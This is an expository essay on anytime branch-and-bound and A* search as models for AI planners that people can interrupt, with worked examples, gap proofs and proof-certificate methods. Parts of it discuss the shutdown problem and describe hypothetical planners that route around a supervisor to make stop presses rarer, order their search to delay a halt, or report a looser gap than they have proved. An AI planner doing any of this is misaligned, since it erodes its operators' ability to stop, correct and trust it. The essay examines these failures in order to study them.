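# Anytime branch-and-bound as a model for interruptible AI planners

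## Planning, searching and being told to stop

Branch-and-bound is a search method for optimization problems. It splits the set of possible answers into smaller sets and discards any set that provably contains nothing better than the best answer found so far. A user can halt it at almost any moment and get an answer, plus a limit on how far that answer falls short of the best possible one (the optimality gap). That makes it an attractive model for AI planners that people must be able to stop. But people can mean quite different things by stopping a planner, and how good the model is depends on which they mean.

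### Planning as search

An AI planner is a program that works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. The usual formal model is a state space, which has five parts: a set of states the world could be in, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the state each action leads to, and a test for whether a state satisfies the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a goal state. The online textbook section *3.2 State Spaces* (artint.info) adds a criterion for which plans are acceptable. The criterion may accept any plan that reaches the goal. If each action has a cost, it may instead require the optimal plan, which has the lowest total cost, or accept any plan close to optimal, such as one within 10%.

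A delivery robot is in the middle of a long corridor with three parcels, one each for rooms A, B and C. Room A is two minutes to the east, room C is six minutes to the east, and room B is three minutes to the west. A state records where the robot is and which parcels it still carries, and the cost of a plan is its driving time. Always driving to the nearest remaining room gives the order A, C, B, which takes 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 minutes. The best order is B, A, C, which takes 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 minutes. The nearest-room plan delivers every parcel but takes a quarter longer than the best plan.

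Three parcels can be delivered in six orders, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer some 77 years to compare at a billion orders a second. Some methods skip most of this work on many problems, but nobody knows one that does so on all of them. *Optimal Solutions to Large Logistics Planning Domain Problems* (Paul, Röger and colleagues, 2017) studies parcel delivery by truck and aeroplane, where a program can find *some* plan in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost limit is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can find the cheapest plan unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A fast method can always get within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Paul and colleagues did find optimal plans for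 the largest problems from the 1998 and 2000 International Planning Competitions. Planning in general is probably harder still. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, by Aghighi and Bäckström, gives its complexity as PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete.

Even when a planner can find the optimal plan, it may not be worth the wait. If the robot spends four minutes in the corridor searching for the 12-minute round, it finishes a minute later than if it had set off at once on the 15-minute one. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) covers both problems where computing the optimal answer is infeasible and problems where it is merely uneconomical.

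### Algorithms that can stop early

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" in their 1988 paper *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Their example was a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. More analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies, and a correct answer is useless if it comes too late.

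Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms with three properties. A scheduler can suspend and resume them with negligible overhead, it can terminate them at any time and get some answer, and the answers improve in a well-behaved way as time passes. They thought the last two properties distinguished anytime algorithms from others. The improvement is easy to secure if the program can compare answers. *1.5 Agent Design Space*, on artint.info, notes that the agent can store the best solution found so far and return it on request. In branch-and-bound, this stored solution is called the incumbent.

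The guarantee of "some answer" is weaker than it sounds. In Dean and Boddy's formal model, a procedure that has found nothing yet returns the "null reaction", which means doing nothing and has a value of zero. That default is fine for a robot parked in a corridor but poor for one in the middle of a road.

Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, split anytime algorithms into two kinds. An interruptible algorithm doesn't need to know in advance when it will be stopped. A contract algorithm is given its total running time in advance, and may have nothing useful to return if someone stops it sooner. Suppose the delivery robot's planner has a ten-second contract, and spends six seconds estimating travel times and four choosing an order. If someone stops it after five seconds, it has no plan, whereas with a five-second contract it would have made rougher estimates and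 had a plan ready.

Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, observes that interruptible algorithms suit more applications than contract algorithms but are harder to build. A general way to make a contract algorithm interruptible, with a small constant penalty, is to run a series of contracts one after another (in the simplest schedule, each twice as long as the last). Zilberstein et al. develop this idea further in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*. In heuristic search, interruptible algorithms are already more common. Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023), in *Triangle Search*, mention only a few contract search algorithms but a wide literature on interruptible ones, with applications that include self-driving cars. People don't usually say in advance when they will stop a planner, so a planner they can stop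 at any time has to use an interruptible algorithm or behave as if it did.

A performance profile plots answer quality against running time, showing how much quality an interruption at a given moment would lose. Dean and Boddy considered several shapes, including a single jump, a straight line that levels off, and a curve of diminishing returns. The corridor robot's profile rises in steps, with the 15-minute round available almost immediately and the 12-minute round some time later. To decide when to stop thinking, one subtracts the value lost by waiting from the curve. In artint.info's worked example, the best moment to act comes after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units the agent would have done better to act on its first guess.

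Performance profiles usually describe averages. Zilberstein's definition maps running time and input quality to expected output quality. Someone who halts the planner can therefore learn from the profile how good such plans tend to be, but not how good the current plan is. The optimality gap applies to the current plan, which is the main reason to single out branch-and-bound from other anytime algorithms.

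Researchers now draw these curves for language models too. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues had seven models from 2024 and 2025 reason about trip-planning problems. They cut off each chain of reasoning after 100, 200 and so on up to 800 tokens (word fragments), then prompted the model again for an itinerary based on the truncated reasoning. A rule-based checker measured what share of the trip's constraints the itinerary satisfied. With ordinary prompting, xAI's Grok-3 averaged 66.8% over all the cut-offs and reached 74.7% at the largest budget, which is roughly what one would hope for from an anytime algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B averaged 37.9% and ended on 36.7%. On competition mathematics it averaged 43.9% and ended on 32.0%, so it must have done better at some earlier cut-off.

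The Anytime Index, the summary score that Zhang and colleagues propose, hides such declines because it gives a model at each budget the best score it has reached up to that point. A working planner can match that score only if it keeps its earlier plans and can tell which is best. In trip planning, the checker could identify the best plan, but a model working on a mathematics problem has no answer key.

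### Three meanings of "stop"

Zilberstein lists three reasons to interrupt a computation: nobody needs the result any more, something more urgent needs the processor, or the result is already good enough. In each case what ends is a computation. People who want to stop an AI planner may have two other things in mind. They may want to end the execution of a plan that is already under way. Or they may want to shut down or correct the agent itself, the thing that makes the plans. (This division isn't standard terminology. It comes from putting the literature on anytime search next to the literature on shutdown.)

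Five minutes into its 12-minute round, the robot has dropped off the parcel for room B, is a minute west of where it started, and still has two parcels aboard. The 12-minute figure and any optimality gap that the planner reported apply to the complete round, so neither measures how bad it would be to leave the robot there. Stopping also has physical consequences. According to artint.info, a moving robot has momentum and can't stop immediately, and people walking behind it may run into it if it stops suddenly. Dean and Boddy's analysis mostly sets these consequences aside, since it assumes that carrying out a reaction takes negligible time. They warn that dropping this assumption can make the planning problem arbitrarily complex.

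Shutting down the agent is a longer-term matter. The operator may want to turn it off permanently or change what it optimizes, and needs the shutdown button to work next month as well as today.

A robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. If its stop button reaches only the planning software, pressing the button during planning yields a usable route at once, but pressing it while the robot is driving does nothing, because the wheels are following a route the software has already handed over. If the robot instead has a brake that brings it safely to rest anywhere in the corridor and plans with the ten-second contract algorithm, it can halt while driving, but interrupting it five seconds into planning produces no route.

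A third robot has the good brake and an interruptible planner. It also has data on its past rounds, which show that a supervisor at the west end of the corridor often presses the stop button in the morning and goes to lunch at noon. The planner minimizes expected delivery time, and stops cause delays, so it schedules the west end for after noon. The button still works whenever someone presses it, but the planner's choice of route has made presses rarer. An ordinary cost function and a model of the world that includes the supervisor are enough to produce this behavior, without a built-in drive for self-preservation.

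### The shutdown problem

The third robot is a toy case of what Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call the shutdown problem. They consider an agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and look for a function that meets five requirements. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. It must give the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximize the function that the programmers wrote as a first attempt to describe their goals.

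In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing agents that shut down when a shutdown button is pressed, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The competence condition is needed because an object that does nothing would meet the others. Thornley also worries that if only useless agents can be made safely stoppable, some developers will build useful ones that aren't.

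Corrigibility covers more than shutdown. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new systems. Thornley's narrower notion of a "shutdownable" agent leaves out repair, modification and successors.

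Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown even from the short list. The paper considers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and in those cases it may be acceptable for an agent to encourage people to stop it before the disaster. Thorstad also argues that existing arguments for why this catastrophic version is difficult need substantial extra assumptions and evidence. For an everyday planner, some form of the ban still seems worth having, one that lets a robot report a faulty brake and ask to be stopped but forbids it from ramming a wall until somebody presses the button.

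The problem doesn't arise for every program. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, but harder when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building new agents without buttons. Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a harmless case because it can't prevent people from shutting it down, and contrasts it with an imagined agent that can disable its own off-switch.

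A textbook branch-and-bound program is like MuZero in this respect. The corridor robot's state space contains rooms and parcels, and no action in it affects a stop button or a supervisor. But the designer chose that state space, and the designer of a more capable planner would have good reasons to include people.

Branch-and-bound fits the first meaning of "stop", in which someone ends the computation and gets a usable plan with a known margin of error. It is harder to apply to the other two. Its guarantee covers only complete plans, but an operator who halts a moving robot during execution is left with part of one. The same difficulty arises in the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a utility function that describes safe shutdown, and they call this assumption unrealistic because specifying safe shutdown behaviour is itself a hard problem.

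For shutting down an agent, it matters what determines the halting time. In the standard set-up for anytime algorithms, that time may be unknown or have a probability distribution, but the algorithm cannot change it. Soares and colleagues use a model in which the agent's first action affects the probability that the programmers press the shutdown button. They and Thornley both prove theorems about how such agents will use that influence.

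## How branch-and-bound keeps an answer and an error bound at every step

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced branch-and-bound in 1960 in *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems*. They addressed problems with linear costs and constraints in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Researchers now call these problems mixed-integer linear programs. Modern solvers for them still build on branch-and-bound, according to *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2026). Many planning problems fit this form because a variable that equals 0 or 1 can represent a decision about whether to do something.

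Suppose a robot has ten hours and four possible jobs. Job A is worth 40 and takes 4 hours, B is worth 42 and takes 7, C is worth 25 and takes 5, and D is worth 12 and takes 3. The robot must do a job completely or not at all, and the order doesn't matter. Four jobs make 16 sets, nine of which fit into ten hours. One could try them all, but a problem this small makes each step of the search easy to follow.

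### The algorithm

Branch-and-bound keeps an incumbent, which is the best plan found so far, and a list of open nodes. A node is a set of plans that share certain decisions, such as "do B and skip A", and it is open if the program still has to search it. The search starts with one open node, the root, which contains every plan.

To bound a node, the program solves a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some constraints dropped. Here the relaxation lets the robot do part of a job for a proportional share of its value. The program finds the best relaxed plan by taking jobs in order of value per hour (10 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C, 4 for D) and cutting the last one to fit. At the root this gives all of A and six of B's seven hours, worth 40 + 36 = 76. Every real plan is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so no real plan can be worth more than 76.

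Each round of the search goes as follows.

1. Choose an open node. One common rule is to take the node with the highest ceiling.
2. Branch: split the node in two by settling one more decision, normally the one about a job that the relaxation cut into a fraction. One child contains the plans with that job and the other contains the plans without it.
3. Solve the relaxation of each child to get its ceiling.
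4. Prune: discard a child if none of its plans fit, or if its ceiling is no higher than the value of the incumbent.
5. If a child's relaxed solution happens to contain no fractions, it is a real plan, and the best one in that child. Make it the incumbent if it beats the current one, and close the child either way.
6. Put any remaining children on the list in place of their parent. The global bound is the highest ceiling on the list or the incumbent's value, whichever is higher.

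For problems that minimize cost, the same steps work with floors instead of ceilings.

### The four jobs, node by node

The robot's planner first needs an incumbent, which it can get by going through the jobs in the same order and skipping any that no longer fit. This selects A and C, which together take 9 hours and are worth 65. If the search always expands the open node with the highest ceiling, it then needs four expansions.

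| Node expanded | Its children | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | The root: A and 6/7 of B, worth 76 | 76 | 11 |
| Root (76) | With B: B and 3/4 of A, worth 72. Without B: A, C and 1/3 of D, worth 69 | 72 | 7 |
| With B (72) | With A: 11 hours, doesn't fit. Without A: B and 3/5 of C, worth 57, below 65, so discard | 69 | 4 |
| Without B (69) | Without D: A and C, worth 65, a real plan, so close. With D: D, A and 3/5 of C, worth 67 | 67 | 2 |
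| Without B, with D (67) | With C: C, D and 1/2 of A, worth 57, so discard. Without C: A and D, worth 52, a real plan, so close | 65 | 0 |

The planner already had the best plan before the first expansion and spent the rest of the search proving that no other plan is better. If someone had stopped it after the second expansion, it would have returned A and C, with a guarantee that the best plan is worth at most 4 more.

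### Why the guarantee holds

The claim is that L ≤ V ≤ U after every step, where L is the value of the incumbent, V is the unknown value of the best plan and U is the global bound.

The left half is immediate. The incumbent is a real plan, so the best plan is worth at least as much.

The right half holds because, after every step, each feasible plan either lies in some open node or is worth at most L. This is true at the start, when the root contains every feasible plan. Branching keeps it true because every plan in the parent lies in one of the two children. Discarding a child in which nothing fits loses no feasible plans, and discarding a child whose ceiling is at most L loses only plans worth at most L. When a child's relaxed solution is a real plan, it is the best plan in that child, so after the update no plan there is worth more than L. Replacing the incumbent only raises L.

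So the best plan, worth V, either lies in an open node, where V is at most that node's ceiling, or is worth at most L. U is at least as high as L and every open node's ceiling, so V ≤ U. The incumbent, worth L, therefore falls short of the best plan by V − L, which is at most the gap, U − L.

The gap between L and U can't widen as the search goes on, because L never falls and U never rises. U can't rise because each child's relaxation adds a restriction to its parent's, and no new incumbent can be worth more than the existing bound.

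A carelessly written program can also report too low a ceiling if it is interrupted in the middle of a round. Suppose it takes the root off the list, adds the child without B, and is halted before it adds the child with B. The highest ceiling on the list is then 69, but a plan could still be worth up to 72. The program can avoid this error by counting the parent as open until both children have their ceilings, which adds almost no overhead.

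Reading the proof for what it takes for granted gives five conditions. (The list isn't a standard one, though each item is familiar.)

1. The problem stays fixed. If a customer adds a four-hour job worth 50 during the search, the robot could do it along with A for a total of 90, far above the old ceiling.
2. The bound is valid, meaning that each node's ceiling really is at least as high as its best plan. A planner that estimates its bounds by sampling can usually promise this only with some probability.
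3. An incumbent exists.
4. Searching has no side effects. If the planner spends two of the robot's ten hours thinking, A and C no longer fit, and the best remaining plan is A and D, worth 52.
5. The planner reports the gap truthfully. A person who halts the search sees a plan and a number, and has no view of the tree behind them.

### Before the first plan and after the best one

If the search stops before it has an incumbent, it returns only the bound, "no plan is worth more than 76". In Strang and colleagues' statement of the algorithm, which minimizes cost, the incumbent's cost and the gap both start at infinity.

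Designers can often avoid this by supplying a default. In *Branch-and-Bound Method for Just-in-Time Optimization of Radar Search Patterns*, Briheche, Barbaresco and colleagues (2020) choose a set of radar beams that covers an area in the least time. Their default is to use every available beam, which covers the area if any set does. In their small example, this default has an objective value of 13, and the root relaxation gives a lower bound of 5.5. The fourth relaxation they solve yields a pattern with a value of 6. This pattern is optimal because all objective values in the example are whole numbers, so a lower bound of 5.5 rules out any value below 6.

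The job robot's default could be to do nothing, which is worth 0 and leaves a gap of 76. This is Dean and Boddy's null reaction, and it works only where doing nothing is feasible. If a job is compulsory, or the jobs have deadlines and depend on each other, finding any legal plan may be hard, and the planner can't guarantee one by a given time.

A large gap is ambiguous in a different way. It is the sum of two parts:

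U − L = (U − V) + (V − L)

The incumbent's real shortfall is V − L, and the slack in the bound is U − V. The planner can compute only their sum, U − L. In the four-job example, the initial gap of 11 was all slack.

In *Optimal Tourist Problems and Anytime Planning of Trip Itineraries*, Yu, Aslam and colleagues (2014) planned tours for a sensing robot (or a tourist) that has limited time and collects more reward the longer it stays at each site. In one problem with 30 sites, a commercial solver reached a gap of 20% in 2.2 seconds, 10% in 3.7 and 5% in 10.2. The tour it had found by 10.2 seconds was already optimal, but confirming this took 76 seconds. On ten problems with 80 sites each, it always reached a 10% gap, in 22 seconds on average, but closed the gap completely on only one within the 15-minute limit. Briheche and colleagues describe the same pattern for radar, where the solver typically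 gets within 10% very quickly and then spends a long time ruling out possibilities.

The incumbent may become optimal long before the proof or only near the end, depending on the problem. Strang and colleagues measured when a solver first found the optimum. On set covering problems (the radar problem's family), it did so 14% of the way through the run on average, or 25% on larger instances. On multiple knapsack problems, which resemble the job robot's problem but have several time limits at once, it found the optimum at the very end. So a wide gap alone doesn't show whether more time would improve the plan, though experience with similar problems may help.

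A gap of zero guarantees that a plan's value is optimal, but it doesn't determine which plan the robot will carry out, because many plans can have that value. Briheche and colleagues ran a realistic case with 866 candidate beams and found 3,500 different optimal patterns in five minutes. The solver's internal workings determine which of the equally good plans it returns. If people care about a difference between those plans, they have to include it in the objective or the constraints.

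### Search order and learned branching

The proof doesn't depend on which node the program expands next or which decision it branches on, so a poor choice slows the search but doesn't make the bound wrong. If the job planner branches on D first, the two child nodes have ceilings of 70 (with D) and 76 (without D). The global ceiling stays at 76, which is still correct, but the expansion has made no visible progress.

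This freedom makes it safe to let a neural network guide the search. Strang and colleagues' system, PlanB&B, learns which variable to branch on. It adapts the method behind MuZero by training a network to predict how the search tree will grow, then improving its branching choices by planning inside the predicted tree. On four families of problems, at the sizes it trained on, PlanB&B took less than a third as long as the default branching rule of SCIP, a widely used open-source solver. On larger instances it took about three-quarters as long as SCIP's rule, and an older network that imitates a computationally intensive hand-written rule was faster than PlanB&B.

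PlanB&B's networks also predict which nodes the solver will prune, but the system uses those predictions only within the imagined tree. In the real tree, the solver still prunes by linear-programming relaxations, so the guarantee holds even when the networks predict badly. A planner that discarded real nodes because a network predicted they were unpromising would lose the guarantee.

The order in which the planner expands branches affects the gap a person sees when they halt the search. Suppose that after the root, the job planner finishes the branch without B before starting the branch with B. It still needs four expansions and holds A and C throughout, but the ceiling runs 76, 72, 72, 72, 65 instead of 76, 72, 69, 67, 65. After three expansions, the reported gap is 7 instead of 2. A planner that would gain from running longer could in principle choose its order to delay a halt.

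PlanB&B's training target isn't suited to interruption. The system receives a penalty of 1 for each branching decision until the proof is complete, so it learns to finish early. A planner that may be halted at a random moment would be better trained to keep the gap between its best answer and its bound small throughout the search, which may call for different branching decisions.

### How a bound can be wrong

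Suppose the job planner starts with B and D as its incumbent, worth 54, and a bug makes it compute the ceiling of the branch without B as 53 instead of 69. It discards that branch, which contains the best plan, A and C. It then searches the branch with B, finds nothing better than 54, and reports B and D as optimal with a gap of zero. The robot can carry out this plan, but it is worth 11 less than A and C, and nothing in the output shows the error.

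Rounding is one source of such errors. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a limited number of digits. Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024) point out in *MIP-DD* that in this arithmetic (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Solvers compensate with tolerances, treating two numbers as equal if they differ by very little and accepting solutions that violate a constraint very slightly. The effect is usually tiny, but errors can accumulate, and even a small error in a ceiling can make the solver wrongly prune a whole branch.

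Ordinary bugs are the other source of errors. SCIP has more than a million lines of code. Hoen and colleagues built a tool that shrinks a failing problem until a developer can trace the error by hand, and it helped with 24 of the 51 documented fixes for mixed-integer problems over several SCIP releases. One of those errors had been in the backlog for more than three years. Before the search, SCIP runs a routine to simplify the problem, and this routine had to compute the largest total that some terms of a constraint could reach. In the shrunken problem, it computed 153,600 instead of 313,600, which led SCIP to an incorrect solution.

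The tool also compares the solver's bound with a solution that the developers already know. If the job planner reports a ceiling of 60 but a known legal plan is worth 65, the ceiling must be wrong. This test takes little work, but it catches an invalid bound only when the known plan is better than the bound allows.

### Proof logs

Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, describes how one half of an optimality claim is easier to check than the other. Anyone can check the incumbent: A and C take 4 + 5 = 9 hours and are worth 40 + 25 = 65. The claim that nothing better exists comes with no similar evidence, and people usually just trust the solver. A certificate provides that evidence by logging the reasoning behind the solver's bound, so that a separate, much simpler program can check each step.

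For the job robot, one can write such a proof by hand. Let a, b, c and d equal 1 if the robot does the corresponding job and 0 if not. The ten-hour limit is

4a + 7b + 5c + 3d ≤ 10.

Multiply it by 6 and add 16 times the inequality a ≤ 1:

40a + 42b + 30c + 18d ≤ 76.

The value of a plan is 40a + 42b + 25c + 12d, which is never more than the left-hand side, so no plan is worth more than 76. A checker can confirm this with just multiplication and addition, without knowing how the solver found 6 and 16.

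Proving the ceiling of 72 after the first expansion takes two cases. If the plan includes B, multiplying the time limit by 10 and subtracting 28 times the equation b = 1 gives 40a + 42b + 50c + 30d ≤ 72, so the value is at most 72. If the plan leaves B out, adding 4 times the time limit, 24 times a ≤ 1, 5 times c ≤ 1 and 14 times b = 0 shows that the value is at most 69. One of the two cases must hold, so the value is at most 72. This is a complete certificate for a search halted after one expansion, even if the bound has not yet met the incumbent.

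VIPR, a certificate format for integer programs that dates from 2017, uses these same two kinds of step, adding up inequalities and combining cases. It also allows rounding. For example, if a sum of whole numbers is at most 72.6, it is at most 72. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) presents the first SCIP release that can solve mixed-integer linear programs exactly and write a VIPR log of the search. To save time, the exact mode does much of its work in floating point but rounds in the safe direction, so a bound may be slightly loose but is never wrong. Where that fails, it uses exact fractions.

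Exact solving is slower. Hojny and colleagues ran SCIP on a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit. The exact mode solved 161 runs to optimality, and the default mode solved 342. On runs that both modes completed, the exact mode took 6.8 times as long. Part of that slowdown comes from features that the exact mode doesn't have yet. It took only 3.6 times as long as a floating-point version with the same features switched off. If someone halts the planner at a fixed moment, the exact mode leaves a wider gap. It may also find its first incumbent later, because plans that satisfy every constraint exactly are harder to find. Logging and checking take additional time, though according to Hojny and colleagues they take no longer than the solving itself.

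VeriPB is a proof system for problems whose variables are all 0 or 1. When the solver finds a plan worth 65, the log may add the constraint that any further plan must be worth more than 65. If the checker can then follow a derivation to a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, the plan is optimal. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) extended this method to a leading branch-and-bound solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions at the lowest total penalty. The solver bounds a node by finding groups of penalties that no solution in the node can avoid entirely, then adding up the minimum penalty from each group. The log must justify each group and the sum. Vandesande and colleagues found that logging added little time in most cases, but that checking the proofs remained a challenge.

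Other recent work also finds that certificates are manageable on average but large and slow to check in hard cases. Pandey certified 121 results about the smallest possible logic circuits, using proofs from a satisfiability solver rather than branch-and-bound. The median proof took up 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving, but the largest proof was 301 megabytes and took over seven minutes to check. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026), which applies integer programming to mathematics, reports that writing VIPR certificates roughly doubled the solving time and produced 14 gigabytes of proof. This overhead matters less for an interruptible planner than it might seem, because the person who halts it can check the plan at once, start using it, and leave the bound for the checker to confirm later.

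Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for certificates than overhead, and coverage is weakest where a program rewrites the problem before searching. SCIP's VIPR log begins after the simplification stage, so it can't expose errors in that stage, such as the three-year-old one. A separate method can certify the simplification for some problems with only 0-or-1 variables. In the set-theory work, the certificates cover 38 subproblems, but the division into subproblems rests on theorems that no program has checked.

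Rewriting integer programs matters more now that AI agents do some of it. *RPX* (2026) tests certificates for pairs of integer programs in which an agent has reformulated one into the other. The checker compares variable limits, constraints and objectives without solving either program. Over 240 pairs, it took a median of 0.3 seconds and a maximum of 58 seconds. Because it only compares the two programs with each other, it can't detect errors in the original. If the original has the wrong number of hours for job B, the robot can run late even when every certificate passes.

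Certificates also give only partial protection against a planner that misreports its gap, because they stop it from reporting a tighter bound than it can prove but not a looser one. A job planner that has established a ceiling of 67 could submit a valid certificate for 76, and the operator would see a gap of 11 instead of 2. To rule that out, somebody has to inspect the search itself or run it on a system the planner doesn't control.

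For AI planning in the narrower sense, where a plan is a sequence of actions, certified bounds are recent. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, define a certificate that no plan costs less than some amount B. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and a cost already spent. It proves that the set contains the start state at cost zero, that any action from a pair in the set leads to another pair in the set as long as the total cost stays below B, and that the set contains no goal state at a cost below B. A plan costing less than B would therefore stay inside the set at every step, so it could not reach a goal state.

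Dold and colleagues show how A*, a standard plan-search algorithm that also has anytime versions, can log such a proof. By their analysis, this slows the search by at most a constant factor, provided that the heuristic can log its part with equally low overhead. A plan validator checks the plan and computes its cost, and a separate verifier checks the bound against the original task. Their version of A* completes the certificate only when the search ends, because the value of B to prove isn't known until then. But the definition works for any B, including one below the cost of the best plan found so far, so it could also cover a search stopped early.

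## Plan search that can be halted at an unknown moment

Many planners find a sequence of actions by searching a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. The standard algorithm for this is A*, which dates from 1968. Like branch-and-bound, A* puts a bound on the cost of every unfinished plan, but plain A* returns no plan until it has found the best one. Several later versions return a first plan much sooner, and many of them keep the bound.

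### A* and weighted A*

A* keeps a list of open nodes, which are states it has reached but not yet expanded. Expanding a node means working out where each available action leads. For each open node n, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. For a robot in a building, straight-line driving time is admissible because walls can only make the trip longer. A* always expands the open node with the lowest f, and it stops when that node is a goal. If the heuristic is admissible, the plan is then optimal.

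Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a number w greater than 1 and picks the node with the lowest

f′(n) = g(n) + w h(n).

Weighting the heuristic makes the search favor nodes near the goal. Plain A* spends most of its time comparing nearly equal routes, while weighted A* keeps extending one of them.

Suppose a robot can reach its charging dock in 12 minutes by an eastern route, through a hall and up a ramp, or in 10 minutes by a western route, through a yard and a gate.

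| Point | Route | g | h | g + h | g + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | East | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Ramp | East | 9 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Yard | West | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Gate | West | 6 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

A* expands the start, the hall, the yard and the gate, and returns the western route after four expansions. With a weight of 2, the search expands the start, the hall and the ramp, and returns the eastern route after three. That plan is two minutes longer than the best one.

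The plan that weighted A* returns can never cost more than w times the optimum. Call the cost of the best plan C*. Until the search has followed the best plan all the way to the goal, some node n on its route is open, and the search has already found the cheapest way to reach n. Since h is admissible, g(n) + h(n) ≤ C*. Therefore

f′(n) = g(n) + w h(n) ≤ w (g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w C*.

At a goal, h is zero, so f′ equals the cost of the plan. Weighted A* returns a plan only when its f′ is the lowest on the list, so the plan costs at most f′(n), and hence at most w C*. If the heuristic can overestimate, g(n) + h(n) ≤ C* may not hold, and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

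### Searching on after the first plan

*Anytime Heuristic Search* (Hansen and Zhou, 2007) observes that weighted A* need not stop at its first plan. Its algorithm, Anytime Weighted A*, keeps that plan as the incumbent and continues searching. It uses the weighted f′ to choose which node to expand next and the unweighted f to prune, discarding any node whose f is at least the incumbent's cost because that node can't lead to a better plan. The lowest f among the open nodes is also a lower bound on the cost of any plan.

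In the charging example, after three expansions the incumbent plan takes 12 minutes and the only open node is the yard, with an f of 9, so the gap is 3 minutes. Expanding the yard replaces it with the gate, whose f is 10, and the gap falls to 2 minutes. Expanding the gate produces the 10-minute route and empties the open list, so the gap is 0. The search takes five expansions where A* needed four, but it has a usable plan after three.

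The proof of the floor doesn't depend on the weighted ordering. Hansen and Zhou note that any estimate could guide the search, even one that sometimes overestimates, as long as an admissible heuristic does the pruning. A neural network can choose branches in branch-and-bound for the same reason.

The floor needs justification because several routes can lead to the same state. Suppose the robot's planner first reaches the gate by a detour that takes 9 minutes. The gate's f is then 13, although the best plan passes through the gate and takes only 10. An open node's f can therefore be higher than the cost of the best plan through it. But if the incumbent isn't optimal, the lowest f on the list is still no higher than C*, because some open node lies on the best plan's route and the search has reached it in the cheapest way, as in the proof above. Here that node is the yard, and its f is at most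 C*.

The argument depends on the program reopening a node when it finds a better route to it. Otherwise the program may drop that route from its list, and the lower bound it reports may be too high.

Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun introduced Anytime Repairing A*, or ARA*, in 2004 for robot path planning. It lowers the weight in stages, for example by running weighted A* at 2, then 1.9, then 1.8, and reuses earlier work each time. If it finds a better route to a node it has already expanded, it sets the node aside until the next stage. When a stage with weight w ends, the plan is within a factor of w of the optimum. The floor gives a tighter limit, as Hansen and Zhou prove. In the charging example, the weight shows only that the 12-minute plan is within a factor of 2 of the best, while the floor of 9 lowers that factor to 1.34.

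Whether the stages help depends on the problem. Hansen and Zhou ran both algorithms on eight planning problems, starting at a weight of 2 and lowering it by 0.1 after each new plan. The algorithms did not differ significantly on five of the problems. ARA* did worse on the other three, and it expanded more than twice as many nodes on one of them, Freecell-3. On the eight-tile sliding puzzle with an initial weight of 3, ARA* took seven times as long as Anytime Weighted A* with a fixed weight. The main cause was that ARA* sets nodes aside, which can block a good plan for a whole stage. Hansen and Zhou think this matters less in robot path planning, where many routes have nearly the same cost.

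### When the best plan arrives

In one test, Hansen and Zhou aligned sets of five protein sequences, a task that can be posed as a shortest-path problem. The search found the optimal alignment after about 10% of its running time and spent the other 90% proving that nothing was better. Someone who halted it a fifth of the way through would have had the best answer but couldn't yet have known that from the gap.

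The eight problems from past planning competitions varied far more. The table gives the share of all node expansions that the search had made when it found the optimal plan.

| Problem | Weight 2 | Weight 5 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Depots-7 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Driverlog-11 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 18.0% |
| Freecell-3 | 1.7% | No plan | No plan |
| Logistics-6 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 11.0% |
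| Satellite-6 | 14.3% | 8.9% | 13.2% |
| Psr-46 | 69.0% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
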